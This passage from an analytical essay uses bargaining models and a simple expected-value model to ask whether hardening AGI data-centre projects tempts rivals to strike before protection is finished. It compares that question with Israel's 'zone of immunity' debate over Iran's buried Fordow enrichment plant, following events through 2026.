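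The effect of hardening depends heavily on how much the rival expects to lose if the project succeeds. Call this loss *L*, and let *p* be the probability that an attack stops the project. Suppose that attacking would itself cause the rival a loss of 2 units, counting retaliation and the risk of a wider war. An attack reduces the rival's expected loss from the project by *pL*, so it is worthwhile only if *pL* is greater than 2. Suppose also that hardening lowers *p* from 0.8 to 0.1.

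| Rival's expected loss (*L*) | Attack is worthwhile if *p* is above | Unhardened project (*p* = 0.8) | Hardened project (*p* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | never worthwhile | no attack | no attack |
| 10 | 0.2 | attack | no attack |
| 100 | 0.02 | attack | attack |

If Fearon is right, *L* may be so small that a rival would leave even an exposed project alone. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, *L* is enormous, and the builder would have to make an attack almost certain to fail. Hardening prevents an attack only in the middle row. The calculation also leaves out timing. A rival in that row that saw hardening under way would do better to attack before it was finished.

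The *L* in this calculation is what the rival's leaders believe they would lose. Mueller argues that stability depends more on such beliefs than on what AGI can really do, and the same volume's editors point out that even a fantasy of a disarming first strike could motivate an attack. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney's review for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, reduces the case for MAIM to three claims. The first concerns what China will expect to happen to it.

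Leaders can find support for either belief. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A Chinese official who believed him might set *L* very high. In early 2026, however, Mazarr reported that most accounts of Chinese official thinking described a gradual competition, in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival, but he recognizes that governments have little influence over how AGI is portrayed compared with companies that want to attract investors.

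### Four cases

Suppose first that two countries have equally advanced projects and one hardens its own. The other country loses little by leaving that project alone, because it will soon have a similar system anyway. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, expect the major powers to reach important milestones too close together for any one of them to reshape the world order. In that situation, physical hardening is fairly harmless. Computer security could be more troubling if the countries are level only because one has been stealing the other's models. Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. Better protection for the weights would prevent such theft, and might turn near-equality into a widening lead.

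A country with a clear lead causes more alarm when it hardens its AI projects, because its rival can lose the chance to sabotage them, the chance to steal from them and the hope of catching up. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might then prefer preventive war. Wildeford and Delaney describe an American strategy of hardening projects, concealing their progress and promising massive retaliation for any attack. They call it risky but say that it "retains the option of decisive US victory", which appeals to the United States but is also what a rival would fear. If the rival tries to protect its own nuclear forces, the leader could reduce the danger by accepting or even welcoming this. That follows Schelling's advice about buying a padlock for a distrustful partner, and it is more useful here than hardening the leader's own data centres.

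The silo analogy works much better when the country that is behind hardens its project. Its AI poses less of a threat. Mueller lists preserving a monopoly as another possible motive for preventive attack, and protecting the laggard's project makes the leader less tempted to try. The weaker country can also be patient if it knows that its project will survive. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience could help states that lose the initial race to pull ahead later. A leader that believed this might worry more about the laggard's hardening, but it would have time to respond without attacking.

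If both countries harden their AI projects, neither can gain much by sabotaging the other, and their position resembles that of two nuclear powers whose missiles could survive a first strike. The resemblance is close if the projects advance together or if nuclear deterrence will still work after one country builds superintelligence. But two missile forces can deter each other indefinitely, while one AI project may finish well before the other. A country that expected to finish second and believed the winner could disarm it would then be unable to slow its rival without threatening a major war.

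## The closing-window argument: striking before protection is complete

Protection takes time to build, and until it is finished a rival can still attack the project. Israeli officials worried about this kind of deadline when Iran moved nuclear work underground. Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows:

1. An attack on the project now would have a good chance of stopping it.
2. An attack after the protection is finished would probably fail.
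3. The rival can see the protection coming while there is still time to act.
4. The rival thinks the project may well do it grave harm.
5. The builder can't make a believable promise not to do that harm.
6. The harm that the rival expects to avert is greater than the cost of attacking.

The rival therefore does better to attack before the protection is finished, even if it would otherwise prefer to wait. It doesn't have to be aggressive or confused to reach this conclusion.

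### Why the two sides can't simply make a deal

War destroys things both sides want, so two governments should usually be able to find a settlement that each prefers to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to find one. One of his answers was that governments have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. Another was that nobody can force a state to keep its promises. He attributed preventive war to this second problem rather than to the growth of one side's power by itself.

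Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large a shift in power must be to cause a war. Suppose two countries share something worth 1 a year. A war would give the winner all of it from then on, but would destroy a fifth of its value. The declining country has a 0.5 chance of winning this year and only a 0.2 chance from next year. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 a year. If it waits, the rising country could then expect 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year from a war and would accept nothing less. That would leave the declining country 0.36 a year, so a patient government would fight now.

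Both countries would do better if the rising one promised to settle for 0.55 a year permanently. The rising country would get more than the 0.4 it could expect from a war now, and the declining country would get 0.45. But both governments know that in a year the rising country could do better by breaking its promise.

In Powell's model, patient governments go to war if Δ(1 − *d*) is greater than *d*, where Δ is the fall in the declining country's chance of winning and *d* is the fraction of the prize that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If it destroys half, no fall is large enough. Two nuclear powers that expected any attack to become a general war would therefore never attack for this reason, so the danger comes from leaders who think they can keep an attack limited.

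An AI project could shift power in this way, and hardening it removes one of the few ways to enforce a deal. A builder might promise to share the benefits of its system, or to keep the system away from its armed forces. The builder has a reason to keep that promise while its rival can disrupt the project, but much less reason once the project is safe from attack.

Powell also discusses a model of Fearon's in which countries bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. If power shifts smoothly as land changes hands, the countries never fight. The country gaining power takes a little more each time, and the other always finds conceding just as good as fighting. Fighting breaks out only when power jumps, for example when a mountain pass changes hands, and Powell calculates that the jump has to be fairly large. By analogy, a data centre that gains one air-defence battery a year may provoke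 less alarm than a bunker that becomes impenetrable on the day its builders seal it.

The same mechanism can produce preemptive attacks. A government that keeps negotiating when it could strike gives the other side the chance to strike first, which is also a sudden shift in power. Powell adds a different reason for war, the expense of deterring an enemy indefinitely. A rival that expected to pay every year for weapons that can reach ever better-protected data centres might decide that one attack now was cheaper.

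### A model of the window

Suppose a rival believes with probability *q* that a project is dangerous to it. If the project is dangerous, the rival will lose *L* = 100. The rival can attack now, losing *c* = 30 and stopping the project with probability *p* = 0.8. It can also wait until it learns whether the project is dangerous and then decide whether to attack, but an attack would then succeed with probability *p*′.

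Attacking now is worth *qpL* − *c*. Waiting is worth *q* times the larger of *p*′*L* − *c* and 0, because the rival will attack later only if the project proves dangerous and *p*′*L* exceeds *c*.

Let *q* be 0.5. If the project stays exposed, *p*′ is also 0.8. Attacking now is worth 0.5 × 80 − 30 = 10, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (80 − 30) = 25. The rival waits, since there is an even chance that it will find the project harmless and have no need to attack.

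Now suppose the builder starts work on a bunker that will cut an attack's probability of success to 0.2. A later attack would be worth 20 − 30 = −10 even against a project known to be dangerous, so waiting is worth 0. Attacking now is still worth 10, so the rival attacks.

If the builder had finished the same bunker before anyone noticed, the rival would not attack. An immediate attack would have a 0.2 chance of success and be worth 0.5 × 20 − 30 = −20. The bunker provokes an attack when the rival can see it before it is finished.

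When hardening makes a later attack pointless, the rival attacks during construction only if *q* is above *c*/(*pL*), which is 0.375 here. The following table shows the chance that the rival attacks at some point.

| Rival's belief that the project is dangerous (*q*) | Project stays exposed | Rival sees the hardening under way | Builder finishes the hardening unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
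| 0.4 | 40% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 100% | 0% |

Visible hardening is safe when the rival is not very worried about the project. It does the most harm when the rival is just worried enough for hardening to provoke an attack, where it turns a 40% chance of an attack into a certainty. If the rival is already almost sure that the project is dangerous, hardening mainly brings forward an attack that was coming anyway.

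The left-hand column weakens the case for keeping projects exposed. Exposure gives the rival time to recognize a harmless project and spare it, but the rival still attacks a dangerous one. Better information doesn't always bring peace. Powell points out that as Britain became surer of Hitler's aims during 1939, it concluded that it would rather fight than satisfy them. Exposure prevents the attack altogether only if it also deters the builder from starting a dangerous project, as advocates of MAIM hope it will.

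Hardening can also be partial, so that a later attack would still be worthwhile. The rival then attacks now if *p* − *p*′ is greater than *c*(1 − *q*)/(*qL*). The left side is the chance of success that the rival loses by waiting, and the right side reflects the benefit of possibly avoiding an unnecessary attack. At *q* = 0.5 the right side is 0.3, so the rival waits if protection will lower the probability of success from 0.8 to 0.6, but attacks now if protection will lower it to 0.4.

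In this condition, *p*′ is the probability of success at the time the rival learns the truth, which may be well before the builder finishes. Suppose the rival learns it when the bunker is half built and *p*′ is 0.55. Waiting is then worth 12.5 and attacking now is worth 10, so the rival does better to wait, however strong the finished bunker will be.

### Hidden work and mistaken attacks

A builder that expects to be attacked if it visibly hardens its project has a good reason not to start. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro developed this point in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They observe that most large, rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment. If the other side can see the investment, its threat to attack deters the investment and there is no war. But if a state can invest in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact, its enemy knows this and may attack without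 conclusive evidence. They illustrate the theory with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

The window model gives a similar result. Secret hardening is the best outcome for the builder as long as nobody suspects it. But a rival looking at an apparently exposed site may fear that hidden protection will be complete before the rival learns whether the project is dangerous. If the rival gives this probability *s*, waiting is worth only 25(1 − *s*). If *s* is above 0.6, the rival attacks at once, and it may hit a builder that has hardened nothing. Secrecy about the project's progress can have the same effect, because a rival that expects to learn the truth too late gains little by waiting.

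*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models how this unfolds over time. One state can invest in a nuclear weapons programme, and the other gets imperfect glimpses of its efforts and progress. If the two can't agree on a deal, the observer waits until the bomb seems imminent before it attacks. Luck affects how fast the programme advances and when the observer finds out. The bomb sometimes arrives as a surprise, and the observer sometimes attacks a programme that was further from a bomb than it looked.

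In Bas and Coe's model, the window closes when the state gets the bomb. After that, the observer always prefers making concessions to fighting, so there is no war. An AI project has no such obvious endpoint, and Mazarr objects to MAIM partly because there is no clear threshold at which to launch an attack. An observer that can't tell when the danger is imminent may wait too long, or it may treat the completion of a bunker as its deadline because the bunker is visible.

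Bas and Coe also find that attempts to stop proliferation can backfire. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*, a measure such as better intelligence, sabotage or improved means of preventive attack may discourage one proliferator but encourage another. Similarly, a country that prepared to strike exposed data centres might persuade a cautious builder to give up and a determined one to start building underground sooner.

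### How long the window stays open

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) estimate that a buried data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars. They cite no source for either figure, so both are best read as informed guesses. Epoch AI found that ordinary sites take between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt, so a buried one would take 3 to 18 years by their estimate.

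Hendrycks and colleagues add that satellites would see the work, and that rivals might act before their window closed, for example by sabotaging the construction. But if the window stays open for years, the rival has no reason to attack on the first day. It can watch the excavation, try to find out what the project is for, and strike at the last moment if it is still unsure. Suppose that at *q* = 0.5 it has a 60% chance of learning the project's purpose before an attack becomes less likely to succeed. Waiting until then is worth 0.6 × 25 + 0.4 × 10 = 19, almost twice as much as attacking immediately. The overall chance of an attack drops from 100% to 70%, because the rival spares the projects it learns are harmless.

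A rival can wait until the last moment to strike only if it knows roughly when that moment is. Outsiders can watch trucks and cranes, but they may not know how thick the concrete is or when the builder will move the chips in. A government that was nervous, or whose air force needed weeks to prepare, would leave itself a margin by acting earlier.

Slow construction also makes a bunker less useful to its builder. Even the fastest bunker would take three years to complete. If the largest above-ground sites kept doubling in capacity every ten months, they would by then have about twelve times today's capacity. The builder would probably do its most important training elsewhere, and a rival that understood this would expect to still have a chance to interfere after the bunker was finished.

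Other kinds of protection can be put in place much faster. An army can move an air-defence battery to a data centre in days, and engineers can close a security hole in an afternoon. A rival that doesn't see the change coming can't act before it takes effect. An intruder already inside the network is better placed to act, and might damage a training run because it expects to lose its access soon. If a covert operation means a loss of 5 for the rival instead of 30, the condition above gives a threshold of only 0.05. Even a small expected improvement in security could therefore prompt early sabotage, though such sabotage is much less likely than an air strike to start a war.

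Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the greatest danger is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge one another. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, thinks speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. The window model supports Kreps on transparency, since a rival that expects to learn the truth in time has more reason to wait. It doesn't support her on speed, because with the same quality of intelligence, a faster race gives the rival less time to learn the truth.

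### Whether an attack would work

Mazarr doubts that there is a window. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. In the model, an attack is never worthwhile if *p* is already 0.3 or less, so further hardening gives the rival no reason to hurry. Mazarr's argument matters less if the work that worries the rival is done on one or two campuses.

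A government that sees the window closing might still be unable or unwilling to strike. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of research questions, warns that governments are slow and may not develop sabotage methods quickly enough. It also asks whether leaders would use them, since destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation and most historical sabotage took place in wartime.

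Another assumption in the model is that a successful attack removes the danger for good, but the builder could buy more chips and start again, probably with better protection. If a successful attack averts only half of the loss, attacking a half-built bunker at *q* = 0.5 is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 50 − 30 = −10, and the rival would have to be more than 75% sure of the danger before it attacked. If a successful attack averts less than 37.5 of the 100, attacking isn't worthwhile even when the rival is certain.

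How much of the loss a delay averts depends on how far behind the rival is. A one-year delay might be enough for a close competitor to catch up, which would make it nearly as good as a permanent halt, but it would only postpone defeat for a country five years behind. A rival might try to attack again whenever the builder recovered, though *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats whether repeated sabotage is feasible as an open question. If it is feasible, exposed sites are more valuable to the rival than they are in the model, because hardening would prevent future attacks as well as the first.

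*Refining MAIM*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence, examines the same problem. It discusses an earlier proposal under which governments would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. That proposal assumes that others can detect a dangerous level of progress and interrupt it, and that the interruption will keep smarter-than-human systems from being built. The closing-window argument depends on the same assumptions. A rival that doubts them has less reason to fear losing its chance to strike, because it expects a strike to achieve little.

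### Fear of retaliation

The cost *c* includes the harm from any retaliation by the builder. At *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8, attacking a half-built bunker is worth 40 − *c*, so a threat of retaliation that raised *c* from 30 to above 40 would deter the attack.

Suppose that *c* is 60. The rival would still attack an exposed project that it knew to be dangerous, since 80 − 60 = 20. But it would not attack on suspicion alone, and it would not attack at all once the bunker was finished. Visible hardening would then cut the chance of an attack from 50% to zero. The closing-window argument fails here even though the rival sees the work, fears the project and knows that it is losing its opportunity to attack. If *c* is above 80, the rival never attacks and the builder doesn't need the bunker.

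The threat of retaliation can therefore deter attacks until hardening is complete, provided that the rival believes it. The threat is easier to believe for a large attack than for a small one, and Mueller adds that neither side can know in advance how large an attack would have to be to risk a nuclear response. He mentions that a government could make its threats more believable by putting likely targets near civilians, because an attack would then be more likely to escalate. The remote sites that Hendrycks and colleagues prefer are more humane, but they lower *c* and so make a strike on an unfinished bunker more tempting.

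Covert acts such as delaying shipments, corrupting control software or starting a well-placed fire might set construction back by months without giving the builder a clear reason to retaliate. They are the most plausible responses to a closing window when both countries have nuclear weapons. But they are hard to keep limited, since a builder that suspected sabotage might move the work to a secret site.

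### What might drive leaders to attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider when fear of a rival's AGI could lead to war. Clark (2025) quotes the study's four variables in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research: the character of the expected shift in power, how effective the available forms of preventive attack are, the costs of those attacks, and how far leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. If leaders expect the rival to attack them or make extortionate demands once it is stronger, they have less to lose by fighting early.

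These variables correspond fairly closely to those in the model. The size of the shift in power affects *L*, effectiveness is *p*, and cost is *c*. A belief in inevitable conflict raises *q*, because the rival then expects the builder to use whatever power it gains. *L* and *q* are separate in the model, but the same leaders will often be pessimistic about both.

According to Burdette and Demelash, the risk is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, a country that is behind has time to catch up and less reason to attack. Clark concludes that much depends on whether leaders are "AGI-pilled", or convinced that the technology will transform the world. He points out that this is uncomfortable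 for people who want to warn governments about AGI, since a government that believes the warning may become more willing to attack.

A series of RAND exercises gives some evidence that such beliefs affect decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) reports that participants' advice to the American government depended on how much time they thought it had. Those who expected AGI to give a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response that would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. Players don't face retaliation, so real leaders may be more cautious. But such haste would leave less time to check whether a bunker was really about to put a project beyond the reach of an attack.

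Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's theory to AI, is more pessimistic, arguing that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. The difference may arise partly because Burdette and Demelash are writing about AGI, while the essay is about superintelligence, which could produce a much larger shift in power.

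Burdette and Demelash also find that a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. The likely attacker would then be the country that already has AGI, and the country hardening its project would be trying to catch up. The leader would know from experience what such a system can do, so its *q* might be close to 1. At *q* = 0.9, the model's threshold falls to about 0.03, and almost any visible improvement in the follower's protection would be a reason to attack immediately. The leader's AGI might also raise *p* by finding weaknesses in the follower's networks, or lower *c* by improving defences against retaliation. Hardening by the weaker country is therefore less reassuring than the comparison with missile silos suggested, because that comparison ignored the construction period. It remains fairly safe if the weaker country has nuclear forces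 that would survive a first strike, because *c* would then be very high.

Even so, Burdette and Demelash recommend "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", in case AGI turns out to require computing on an enormous scale. Like Frelinger and Mueller, they want AI development to be able to survive an attack. The model supports this once such a network exists. The builder's best chance of completing it peacefully is to start early, while rivals still put *q* below 0.375 and wouldn't attack unless the construction itself alarmed them. But few companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars to protect a project that nobody yet fears.

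## Israel's zone of immunity argument over Iran

Ehud Barak, Israel's defence minister from 2007 to 2013, made the best-known argument about a closing window for attack. It concerned Fordow, a plant Iran built inside a mountain near the city of Qom to enrich uranium, which President Obama disclosed in 2009. Enrichment uses centrifuges to raise the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from less than 1% in natural uranium to under 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons.

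### A deadline before the bomb

In November 2011, Barak said that in about nine months nobody would be able to do anything practical about Iran's nuclear programme. By dispersing and fortifying its facilities, Iran was entering what he called a "zone of immunity". The Washington Institute, an American think tank, observed that no Israeli official had previously made clear that technical limits might end the military option.

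Ronen Bergman interviewed Barak the following January for *Will Israel Attack Iran?* (2012) in The New York Times. Bergman defines the zone as the point at which an attack could no longer derail the project, because Iran would have enough knowledge, equipment and raw material, and would have spread the material among enough underground sites. The zone therefore depended on expertise and duplication as well as depth, but Fordow was the main worry. Outside estimates of its depth differed. Bergman gives an Israeli intelligence estimate of 220 feet (67 metres), while Yaakov Katz of The Jerusalem Post put it close to 100 metres.

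Barak's deadline would arrive before Iran had a bomb, and perhaps before it had decided to build one. The Forward quotes his answer to the suggestion that Israel could wait and see: "What if by then we will not be able to act?" According to Bergman, Iranian scientists were thought to need nine months to assemble a first device once they received the order, and another six to make it small enough for a missile. Israel might therefore get more than a year's warning, but this would be of little use if Iran was enriching uranium where Israeli bombs couldn't reach it.

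Barak told Bergman that Israel would attack only if three conditions held. Israel had to be able to delay the programme substantially and withstand the counterattack; it needed at least tacit support, particularly from the United States; and it had to have exhausted the alternatives and be facing its last opportunity. The closing window was therefore only part of his case for war.

### Different deadlines for Israel and the United States

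The United States had heavier bombs than Israel and the aircraft to carry them. Leon Panetta, the American defense secretary, told Barak that Israel could give Iran only "a black eye", while the United States could "deliver the knockout punch" and destroy Fordow. *Restraining an Ally* (2018), a history of the dispute, traces much of the tension between the two governments to this difference. In January 2012, Bergman reported that Israel thought it had about nine months left in which it could attack effectively, and that the United States had about 15.

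The two governments also disagreed about what they were trying to prevent. Israel's threshold was a protected Iranian programme that could produce a bomb quickly, while Obama's would be crossed only if Iran moved to build one. The United States could therefore wait for better evidence of Iran's intentions, but if Israel waited, it might have to rely on the Americans to act.

Barak sometimes described the American deadline differently. He told Bergman that within a year no limited strike would cause a significant delay, "not for Europe and not for the United States". If he was right, Israel could not wait and depend on the United States to act later. But he also had an incentive to say this, because it could put pressure on Americans who thought they had plenty of time.

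Relying on Washington created a commitment problem between allies, similar to the one Powell describes between enemies. Obama could promise to stop Iran, but Barak told him that no leader could commit to what he would do in a year or two. When the time came, a president would decide according to American interests. Panetta later acknowledged that this was "a lot of trust to place in an ally".

The earlier model can show how much Israel needed to trust the United States to act. Suppose again that there is an even chance that the programme is dangerous, that Israel would lose 100 from a dangerous programme, and that attacking now is worth 10. If Israel waits, it can no longer attack effectively alone, but the United States may attack a dangerous programme with a 0.8 chance of success. Israel would still lose 30 from Iranian retaliation if the Americans attacked. If *r* is the probability that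 they would attack a dangerous programme, waiting is worth 0.5 × *r* × (80 − 30), or 25*r*, so Israel should wait if *r* is above 0.4.

But Israeli leaders spoke of a threat to the country's existence. If the loss is 1,000 instead of 100, attacking now is worth 370, and even a late Israeli attack with a 0.2 chance of success would be worthwhile if the Americans did nothing. With that option, waiting is worth 85 + 300*r*, so Israel should wait only if it is at least 95% sure of American help. A promise that would be enough for a government that saw Iran as a serious problem might therefore be too weak for one that saw it as a mortal danger.

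### A warning used as leverage

Israel also used its deadline to bargain. According to *Restraining an Ally*, it deliberately led the United States to think an attack might be imminent. It wanted crippling sanctions on Iran's oil and banks, and a credible American military threat against Iran. In 2011, Israeli leaders ordered the army and the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, to prepare for a possible strike within 15 days. They refused Panetta's request for advance warning.

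It is hard to tell how much of this was bluff. Tamir Pardo, who then ran the Mossad, later said he had wondered whether Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and Barak ever meant to attack. *Restraining an Ally* also reports that, according to Barak, someone close to Netanyahu suggested in the summer of 2012 that Israel strike two weeks before the American election, so that Obama would feel obliged to support it. Barak's statements are good evidence that burial made Israel more anxious and assertive, but weaker evidence that Israel would have attacked.

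Better weapons would have given Israel more time. In the model, suppose new bombs raise the chance that a later Israeli attack succeeds from 0.2 to 0.7. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × (70 − 30) = 20. Attacking now is worth only 15, even if the same bombs raise the chance of success today from 0.8 to 0.9, so Israel waits.

In 2008, Israel asked the Bush administration for several weapons, and Defense Secretary Robert Gates recommended refusing them all. He thought supplying them would signal support for an Israeli attack and give a foreign country control over important American interests. Members of Congress have since proposed giving Israel the largest American bunker-busting bombs, including in bills introduced in 2020 and 2025. According to the model, such a transfer could reduce the pressure to attack early. It could also make it easier for Israel to start a war that the United States would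 have to join. Israel would also need aircraft large enough to carry the bombs.

### The 2012 debate over an American strike

Two Georgetown professors, both former Pentagon officials, disagreed over whether the United States should attack Iran itself. In *Time to Attack Iran*, Matthew Kroenig argued that a carefully managed strike could remove the nuclear threat and that Washington could limit the consequences. Colin Kahl's reply, *Not Time to Attack Iran*, compares Kroenig's reasoning to the case for invading Iraq a decade earlier.

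Kroenig gave the United States about six months to act. In a passage reproduced on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Kahl objected that this was the time Iran might need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium. A testable device would take at least a year, and one that could go on a missile would take considerably longer. This was a strong objection to an immediate American attack. It was less reassuring to Israel, whose deadline depended on when Iran's nuclear facilities would be too well protected under a mountain for Israel to destroy, not on when Iran could build a bomb.

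Another reply, *The Flawed Logic of Striking Iran*, argues that Kroenig contradicts himself about Iran's leaders. He expected them to take great risks once they had a bomb, but his case for a limited strike assumed they would be cautious after an American attack. In the model's terms, he set *L* high and *c* low by making opposite assumptions about the same people. A further response in *Foreign Affairs* argued that bombing would be only a temporary fix and that the United States should plan a larger operation to destabilize the regime.

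Israeli experts disagreed just as sharply about what an attack would achieve. Bergman reports that the air force believed it could set the programme back three to five years. Rafi Eitan, a veteran Mossad officer and former cabinet minister, expected a delay of less than three months, because Israel would hit the entrances to underground sites and Iran would rebuild them. If he was right, Israel had little to lose by missing its chance to attack. Meir Dagan, Pardo's predecessor at the Mossad, called an attack a "foolish idea" that would start a war with Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, and bring missile attacks on Israeli cities.

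### No strike in 2012

Bergman concluded that Israel would attack during 2012. Gary Sick (2012), an American specialist on Iran, replied within days that it would not, and he was right. The Jewish Press (2012) reported in November that Barak had moved the critical point to the following spring or early summer. By the time of that report, Iran had installed nearly 2,800 centrifuges at Fordow, close to the plant's capacity, but was running only about a quarter of them. It had also turned some of its medium-enriched uranium into reactor fuel.

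Netanyahu had meanwhile told the United Nations that Iran must not accumulate enough medium-enriched uranium for a bomb, and Iran kept its stock below that amount. This limit was easier to check than Barak's zone because inspectors could weigh the uranium. Iran could also stay below it without dismantling Fordow.

In recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015, Barak gave several reasons why Israel had not attacked Iran. In 2010 the military chief did not consider the army ready, in 2011 two ministers changed their minds, and in 2012 the timing clashed with a joint exercise with American forces. His account may be self-serving, but it suggests that the burial of Iran's facilities was not the only obstacle.

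In July 2015, Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers not to enrich uranium at Fordow for 15 years. It could keep 1,044 centrifuges there, but no nuclear material, and inspectors would have access. Iran kept its tunnels, but while it obeyed the agreement, it enriched uranium at Natanz, a less protected site. This restored much of the opportunity to strike that Barak had expected Israel to lose in 2012. Netanyahu still opposed the agreement, partly because its limits would expire.

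The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow in November 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% there by November 2022. Enriching uranium from 60% to weapons grade takes comparatively little work.

### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025 and badly damaged Natanz, partly by destroying the plant's electricity supply. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, thought the sudden loss of power had probably wrecked many of the centrifuges underground. But Israel had no bomb that could reliably reach Fordow's halls. On 22 June, American bombers dropped 12 of their heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, and American forces also struck Natanz and Isfahan, another major nuclear site.

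American officials said the strikes had set Iran back about two years, while a leaked assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. These estimates may partly concern different things, since Iran needs both centrifuges and uranium to make a bomb, and the strikes did much more damage to the centrifuges. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) states that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan that nobody has been able to inspect.

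Iran told the IAEA about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network at Isfahan, but the IAEA still doesn't know its exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites.

According to UN experts, Iran has more than 970 pounds (about 440 kilograms) of uranium enriched to 60%. If Iran enriched it further, it would be enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's usual yardstick. *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat* (Cook, 2026) reports that observers think much of the uranium is in the Isfahan tunnels, and Grossi said in March 2026 that the IAEA believed a significant amount was there. A few hundred kilograms of uranium were much easier to keep safe in a tunnel than a large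 plant with thousands of delicate machines, which was hard to protect even inside a mountain.

### The war of 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026. The war has had much wider aims and effects than Israel's earlier raids on single reactors, so it isn't a clean test of what happens when a state hardens a nuclear plant. It left the fate of Iran's uranium unsettled.

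*Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relays a CNN report that Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the access points to its uranium in June, as the two governments moved towards an interim agreement. American intelligence sources said that this would make the material harder to remove or destroy, and could help Iran claim that it couldn't reach the uranium either. The rubble would slow an Iranian attempt to build a bomb as well as keep commandos out.

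President Trump signed the agreement on 17 June. It called for Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium and waived American-backed sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). In July, Ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, described satellite pictures showing almost no activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan, though Iran was still working on a deeper site near Natanz.

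The agreement soon broke down. By August, The Irish Times (2026) was reporting that attempts to revive it had failed and that Washington accused Iran of not reopening the Strait of Hormuz to shipping as promised. In late September, Ravid (2026) described the two sides as stuck over the American naval blockade and Iran's nuclear concessions in *U.S.-Iran talks yield little, raising odds of renewed combat*. According to RFE/RL, Iran's security chief repeated in November that the uranium would not leave the country.

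The blockade continued in early December 2026. In November, Iran had fired drones and missiles at Kuwait and Bahrain, and American forces had disabled two ships trying to get through the blockade. Newsroom America's *FDD Tracker* (2026) reports that Trump said he would probably decide early in 2027 whether to order major military action. After two bombing campaigns, the IAEA still cannot account for the uranium that would be most useful for building a bomb quickly.

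### Did burial invite, delay or redirect the attack?

If burial invited attack as the closing-window argument predicts, Israel should have struck in 2012 or 2013, while Iran was filling Fordow with centrifuges. It waited until 2025, long after Barak's deadline. The biggest changes by then were that Iran had far more highly enriched uranium, which made an attack more urgent, and that Israel had damaged Iran's air defences and badly weakened Hezbollah the year before, which made an attack less risky. Netanyahu said that he had ordered preparations in November 2024, so Iran's announcement of the Isfahan plant the day before the attack can't have prompted it.

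Iran's burial of nuclear facilities contributed to the crisis of 2011 and 2012, and possibly to earlier covert action. *Restraining an Ally* reports that fear of an Israeli attack helped persuade the United States to join Israel in Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. But that fear had several causes, and many Israelis wanted action against Natanz before they knew about Fordow.

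Some evidence supports the view that burial delayed an attack for thirteen years. Israel bombed exposed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but did not bomb Iran's nuclear plants until 2025. According to Bergman, though, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon had already declined to bomb Natanz after its discovery in 2002, before Fordow existed. Iran was also farther away than Iraq or Syria and better able to retaliate. It did not enrich uranium at Fordow from January 2016 to November 2019, so the nuclear agreement explains Israel's restraint in those years better than burial does.

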